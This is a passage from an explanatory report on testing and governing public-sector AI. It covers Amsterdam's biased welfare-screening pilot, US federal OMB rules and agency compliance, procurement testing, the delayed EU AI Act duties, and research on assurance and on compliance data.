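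The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also examined its caseworkers' choices, which few organisations do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

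The city then reweighted the training data, making some cases count more than others. Among the investigation-worthy cases, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. This weakened the link between non-Western nationality and investigation-worthy cases in the data used to retrain the model.

Wrong flags became almost equal across nationalities, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. But Lighthouse found that the gap in false discovery rates had grown, and so had the gap between parents and other applicants. The city hadn't checked for bias against parents.

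The published accounts describe no further consequence-free test of the reweighted model on new applications before Amsterdam moved on to a live pilot. In Toronto, such a test showed that the repair had worked.

### What happened in the pilot

Sources differ on when the pilot ran. The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register describes a pilot planned for April to July 2023 but gives September as the end date. The city's later account on Openresearch.amsterdam gives April to August, and Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. According to the Pulitzer Center, the pilot started with a limited set of applicants, so the city may have begun in April and extended the model to all applications in June. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications in total.

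The bias had reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. According to Lighthouse, the city also investigated more people than before, while the chance that an investigation was justified barely changed.

The city's own account, on Openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. If the city investigated more people and was right about equally often, the number of false positives must have risen, so the two accounts can't both be right unless they use different baselines. Lighthouse's account is better supported because Lighthouse published the counts behind its analysis, while the city's summary gives none.

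In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the project. The city council agreed on 17 April 2024. (Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end to the autumn of 2024, which seems to be a mistake.)

### Why the pilot went wrong

The extra investigations probably happened because the model had learned from data in which more than half of the cases were worth investigating, so it overstated the risk for ordinary applicants. Suppose 50% of the training cases and 7% of the new applications were worth investigating, and the cases were otherwise alike. By Elkan's correction, an application with a score of 0.56 would then have about a 9% chance of being worth investigating. To flag only applications with at least a 56% chance, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

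These figures are illustrative, because 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, not the share that should have been flagged. But they show how far the threshold could have been from what the city wanted. Flagging at a 9% chance treats a missed case as about ten times as bad as an unnecessary flag, which is odd for a city trying to investigate fewer people. Lighthouse also concluded that the threshold was too low and would have been easy to raise. A silent run of the final model would have shown the number of flags before anyone faced an investigation.

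The threshold doesn't readily explain why the bias reversed. The reweighting may have suited the applicants of 2021 and 2022 better than those of 2023. The labels may also have contributed. If investigators were more willing to confirm a flag on a migrant, flags on Dutch applicants would look wrong more often even if the model treated both groups alike. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the city could test for it by having two investigators judge the same files without seeing the applicant's nationality.

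Some of the reversal may also have been due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 11% of the women and 9% of the men, a relative difference of 22%. The confidence interval for this two-point gap would run from about one point lower for women to five points higher.

The city would have needed about 7,000 applications to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gap. At the pilot's pace, collecting them would have taken one to two years. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing, which was roughly the right amount.

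The lack of a control group made the results harder to interpret. Lighthouse reports that the model fully replaced the old process during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two. But the Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed each application alongside the model. The procedure in the Algorithm Register may explain the difference. Enforcement staff checked the applications that the model flagged, while other staff processed the rest and could still refer any that worried them. People therefore handled every application, but this procedure wouldn't show which applicants caseworkers would have chosen for a check without the model.

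It also included no random check of the applications that the model passed, so the city couldn't reliably estimate how many problems it missed.

The city could have kept a control group by sending a random half of the applications through the old process. Alternatively, the model and a caseworker could each have screened every application separately. Investigators would then have examined everyone either had flagged, plus a random sample of the rest, without knowing who had flagged whom. That would have compared the two on the same people, but would have required investigating more of them.

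### Should the city have tried it?

The evaluation can be seen as a success, because the city tested an idea, found that it didn't work and stopped after about 1,600 applications. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte, much less than a biased system could have cost if it had run for years.

Others think the city should have stopped the project before the pilot. In March 2022, the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, called for an end to the project. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running everyone's personal data through an algorithm was disproportionate. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, argued that Smart Check would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment and that nobody had shown it was necessary. He also warned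 that equal results by nationality could hide unfairness to smaller groups, such as migrant women.

A better pilot wouldn't have answered the objection about proportionality, because that objection concerns what a city may do with people's data, however accurate the model is. Evidence could partly address De Zwart's warning about smaller groups, but 1,600 applications were too few to compare even men with women with much confidence. The city had also set the condition that it must rule out unintended discrimination with certainty, which no trial can do. A trial can only show that a gap is probably smaller than some margin, which the city would have had to choose beforehand.

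Even if the experiment was legitimate, the city should have run a silent trial first. The trial could have shown that the reweighted model flagged too many people, and perhaps that its bias had changed direction. The city found this out by sending real applicants to investigators.

Stopping didn't remove the bias either, because the city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, said that many of de Zwart's concerns also apply to the caseworkers. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

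## Who decides that the evidence is enough, and what do the rules require?

In Amsterdam, one official had the authority to end the welfare-screening project, but no result could have met the city's demand for certainty that the model didn't discriminate. An organisation needs both an official who can refuse a system and a standard that a good system could meet.

### Making the decision

A useless system can pass by luck if an organisation sets its pass levels after seeing the results. If such a system has a 20% chance of looking good on each of five independent measures, it has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of looking good on at least one. If a pass level turns out to be badly chosen, the organisation can change it, but it should record the reason and test the system again on fresh cases.

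One named official should decide whether to accept the remaining risk. The best choice is usually whoever answers for the service, such as the council's head of benefits, because that person is responsible for complaints as well as savings. A project manager whose promotion depends on the launch is a poor choice. Before the official decides, someone who neither built nor chose the system should recalculate the main figures from the raw results, look for cases the team left out, and send any objections straight to the official. A small council with nobody suitable to do this check could ask a neighbouring council for a reviewer.

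The official can also approve part of a system. Suppose the council requires the whole 95% confidence interval for wrong answers to lie below 5%. In the final test, its chatbot gets 36 of 1,200 general enquiries wrong, or 3%, with an interval of 2.0% to 4.0%. It gets 12 of 300 enquiries about eviction wrong, or 4%, with an interval of 1.8% to 6.2%. The chatbot has passed on general enquiries but not on eviction. If it reliably recognises eviction enquiries, the council can launch it for everything else and send those to advisers. The official's record of the decision might be:

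| Entry | Council's record |
|---|---|
| Approved use | Residents' general questions about benefits and council tax |
| Excluded use | Questions about eviction, and any decision on a claim |
| Evidence | Version tested, dates, results for both groups, reviewer's comments |
| Remaining risk | Up to about 4% of answers may be wrong. Accepted by the head of benefits |
| Retest after | A new model version, a change in benefit rules or a new group of users |
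| Suspend after | 12 wrong answers in a monthly check of 200, or one answer on the list of unacceptable failures |
| Fallback | The phone line, with enough trained advisers to take every enquiry |

The last entry is easy to neglect, but if the council has let its advisers go, it can't easily switch the chatbot off, even when the record requires it.

The official also has to decide when to stop collecting evidence. Suppose another month of testing would cost the council £10,000, including the savings it would miss by launching later. If the month has a one-in-ten chance of revealing a fault that would otherwise do £200,000 of harm, the testing is worth £20,000 and the council should wait. If the chance is one in a hundred, the testing is worth £2,000 and the council should launch. The figures will be guesses, but writing them down lets the reviewer challenge them.

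### What American agencies must do

American federal agencies have had rules for such decisions since April 2025, when the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The memo concentrates on "high-impact" AI, which is AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety.

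OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including medical diagnosis, hiring, detecting fraud in government services and detecting weapons in law enforcement. A federal version of the Universal Credit advances model would therefore be on the list. An official can still conclude that a listed use isn't high-impact, but has to notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and the officer can reverse the conclusion. For high-impact uses, agencies outside the intelligence community must follow seven minimum practices:

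| Practice | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | Test the system and plan how to reduce its risks |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, expected benefit, data, costs, possible harms and plans for reassessment |
| Monitoring | Look for harm and for changes in the system, its data or its setting |
| Training | Teach operators to interpret the output and act on it |
| Human oversight | Keep people accountable and, where practicable, provide a fail-safe |
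| Appeals | Offer affected people a timely human review and, when appropriate, an appeal |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate |

The testing must reflect the outcomes the agency expects in real use and identify the expected benefits. An agency that can't see a vendor's code, model or data can query the system and observe its answers, or send test cases to the vendor and receive the results. Sending test cases reveals them to the vendor, but OMB's separate memo on buying AI directs agencies to keep their evaluation data inaccessible to the vendor, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Querying the system is therefore the better method, as long as the contract protects the questions.

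OMB sets no pass mark, number of test cases or limit on errors. This is reasonable because no single figure would suit both a colonoscopy tool and a fraud model, but it leaves each agency to choose its own standard. The impact assessment must compare the expected benefit with existing processes, but the agency may use qualitative analysis instead of figures. Someone inside the agency who took no part in development must review the assessment. The official who accepts the risk must receive the reviewer's comments and sign, but OMB doesn't require the official to act on the comments.

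Pilots are exempt from the seven practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must still let people opt in and out where possible, and apply the practices where practicable. The exemption suits a pilot that follows a silent trial, but it could also cover one that skips that step, as Amsterdam's apparently did.

The chief AI officer can also waive a practice after finding in writing that following it would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. Without a waiver, an agency must safely discontinue any high-impact use that doesn't follow the practices. The agency must also plan to reassess a system after a significant modification, meaning a change that makes earlier evaluations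 misleading. Using the system for a new purpose can count, even if the software stays the same.

### What agencies did by the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the practices or stop. FedScoop contacted 28 of them that month and reported what it learned in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Response | Examples |
|---|---|
| Reported compliance | Labor, with one high-impact use, and Veterans Affairs, with 90 in deployment |
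| Withdrew uses | Veterans Affairs retired four or moved them back to pre-deployment, and State retired one |
| Reclassified uses as not high-impact | Energy reclassified two and the Environmental Protection Agency one |
| Left requirements unfinished | NASA had not completed an independent review, and State listed no appeals process for two uses |
| Published no update | Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation |

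The withdrawals may mean the rule worked, since an agency is supposed to stop using a system it can't show is safe. Some of the reclassifications also look sensible. The Energy Department reclassified two systems, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant that seems unlikely to be the main basis for decisions about people's rights. The missing updates are more worrying. Homeland Security was using Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph people and identify them by matching their faces or other features against a database.

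Agencies have a reason to define "high-impact" narrowly, because reclassifying a system takes a written explanation, whereas complying may take months of testing. The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses. In September its inspector general pointed to a pilot that was meant to detect fraud in pandemic loans and was missing from the agency's inventory. The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact, but managers disagreed, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The agency has since agreed to improve how it identifies such uses.

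Much of the disagreement is over the words "principal basis". In August 2026 the government's personnel office, OPM, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. OPM reasoned that if an official independently reviews the supporting data and logic before adopting the AI's work, that review is the justification for the decision. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who objects that a tool can greatly affect an outcome and still not be subject to the safeguards.

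OPM's reasoning works for the applicants whom the official actually reviews. Suppose a tool recommends 20 of 400 applicants and the official reads those 20 files carefully. The official has good grounds for choosing among the 20, but only the tool has considered the other 380. Similarly, staff refuse a Universal Credit advance because of the evidence they find, but the model's flag delays the claimant's payment until a check is done.

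Independent review also takes staff time, which some agencies lack, according to an Agriculture Department IT official cited in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026). An agency that relies on human review to avoid the testing rules should at least test its reviewers, for example by giving them recommendations it knows to be wrong.

### Testing what agencies buy

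GAO examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies and interviewed officials at those agencies and the Commerce Department. Officials at all five agencies struggled to choose methods to test AI before and after awarding a contract. GAO didn't select the purchases to represent the whole government, but they show how ordinary purchasing decisions can make testing harder.

The disaster agency FEMA wanted a generative AI tool to help communities write plans for reducing the damage from hazards. To meet its deadlines, it bought the tool through an existing contract, which limited the terms it could add, so it couldn't require the vendor to test the tool after the award. In another case, a property-management agency received a chatbot as an extra with its maintenance software. The agency had never specified a need for one, so an evaluator would have had no stated purpose to test it against.

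Before full use, Veterans Affairs retired a system that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts, because the improvement over existing tools didn't justify the extra cost. But officials didn't document what they had learned, even though the department was buying other AI for suicide prevention. Similarly, FEMA staff noticed that a model for assessing disaster damage had difficulty distinguishing types of dwelling. They told the vendor but kept no record for colleagues who might use the model elsewhere.

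The managers of Maven, a military project that analyses images to identify possible targets, gave several vendors small contracts and tested their systems before making larger purchases. They had learned from early contracts that they couldn't hold vendors to requirements they hadn't written down.

### The EU's duties and their delay

The EU's AI Act imposes many of the same requirements by law, mostly on the provider. For high-risk systems, Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life and to test it before sale against metrics and thresholds that are set in advance and suit its intended purpose. Article 10 requires the training and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. This goes further than the public summary of training data required for general-purpose models. Article 11 requires technical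 documentation before the system goes on the market. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and the provider must state the accuracy in the instructions.

The deployer has to follow those instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. Public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. As in the United States, a system on the high-risk list can be exempt from most duties if it poses no significant risk. This exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, so a welfare-screening model would be unlikely to qualify.

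None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, education and benefits. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. According to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a supplier can keep selling new units of an exempt model if the design stays the same. This gives a private supplier a reason to put off a major redesign, even one that would fix a fault.

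The official reason for the delay is that the technical standards were late, and so were the national bodies meant to oversee the rules and check compliance. Without standards, a provider can't be sure what "appropriate" accuracy means and may have to redo its tests when they arrive. Opponents can reply that people applying for jobs and benefits will go another 16 months without the rules' protection. Providers can also meet many of the duties without a standard, such as documenting their data and setting thresholds before testing. Late standards are therefore a better reason to delay formal conformity checks than to delay the testing itself.

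The standards could also be late again. The European Commission had proposed starting the duties only after it confirmed that standards and compliance tools were ready, but the Council and Parliament preferred fixed dates. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but it may arrive before the standards do. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and criticises the delay for only giving lawmakers "more time" instead of fixing this.

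An organisation that starts collecting evidence close to the deadline may not finish in time. The benefits office that needed ten months to find 100 faulty paper applications, for example, would have to start by early February 2027 to finish before the duties apply.

### Does compliance show that a system works?

An agency can complete every required form and still have a poor system. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, describe a related mistake with self-driving cars. California has required companies to report when the automated system disengages during road tests, and a national regulator collects crash reports. These reports help regulators notice problems, but people also use them to compare companies, and the reports alone aren't enough for that.

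Suppose one company reports 20 crashes in 10 million miles and another reports five in one million. The second has fewer crashes but two and a half times the crash rate. If it drove only in busy city centres, though, the rates don't show which system is safer. Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators start with the claim they want to make, and then specify what would measure it, how many opportunities for failure there were, under what conditions, and who collected the data and chose the comparison.

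The paper makes an argument about reports from systems already in use and does not study whether compliant systems perform better. But its reasoning also applies to compliance records. If an agency reports 20 appeals after 10,000 refusals, its decisions may be excellent, or few people may know that they can appeal. A legal duty to test is still valuable because it produces evidence, but a reviewer has to read the results, not just confirm that a test took place.

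*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes having outsiders do this reading. In its prototype, an assessor interviews everyone from the organisation's leaders to the people the system affects, and collects data, code and test results. The assessor rates the process and outcomes of each stage of the work separately, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and recommends improvements.

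They tried it on a private firm's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed 11 people in all. They learned that the firm had built its tool partly because leaders wanted to show they were doing something with AI. The intended users had little say, and one designer described "building something that no one was asking for". In the housing project, a staff member who used the tool wanted to know its effect on people but had no way to find out. Testing either model's accuracy would not have revealed these problems.

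However, the researchers didn't collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so the trials couldn't show whether the prototype can judge outcomes. The prototype has a grade for cases where an assessor has inadequate access. The researchers also tested their own method, and they had used the first system to help design it. Six experts they interviewed mostly found the prototype sound and usable, but one said they couldn't "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to it. The experts who doubted that companies would take part suggested versions for particular industries.

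### Incentives and access

A supplier earns money from sales, so it has a reason to publish only its best results. Under the EU's rules, most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems will assess their own compliance. Outside assessors also have a conflict of interest if the supplier chooses and pays them. PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services, sponsors the university centre that partly funded the prototype. That connection is a reason for other groups to repeat the trials, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

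Buyers have their own reasons to approve a weak system, especially after a manager has announced it or spent the budget. OMB creates a similar conflict by putting an agency's chief AI officer in charge of promoting the use of AI, overseeing the safeguards, certifying pilots and granting waivers. An agency could reduce the conflict by having someone outside that office review the waivers. But buyers also lose money and public trust when a system fails, and they sometimes stop in time, as the decision at Veterans Affairs shows.

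A buyer can change the supplier's incentives by withholding part of the price until a comparison with a control group shows the intended outcome. The outcome measure has to be hard to manipulate, which rules out paying a fraud-detection supplier for every refusal.

The buyer has the most influence before it signs the contract. The contract can give it the right to test the system before and after launch, keep records of each output and model version, receive notice of changes, and show everything to an independent reviewer. If a supplier refuses these terms, the buyer may not be able to find out why the system fails or whether an update has changed it.

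Even with a good contract, the people with the best access are rarely the most independent. Lin and colleagues give the example of Waymo, whose mileage records made it possible to compare its driverless cars' crash rate with that of human drivers. Outsiders couldn't have made the comparison from public crash reports, but the company had an interest in the result. Amsterdam's arrangement with Lighthouse Reports is one compromise, although the journalists had to trust the city to run their tests properly. An auditor with legal access to the records could repeat a few of the tests and compare the totals.
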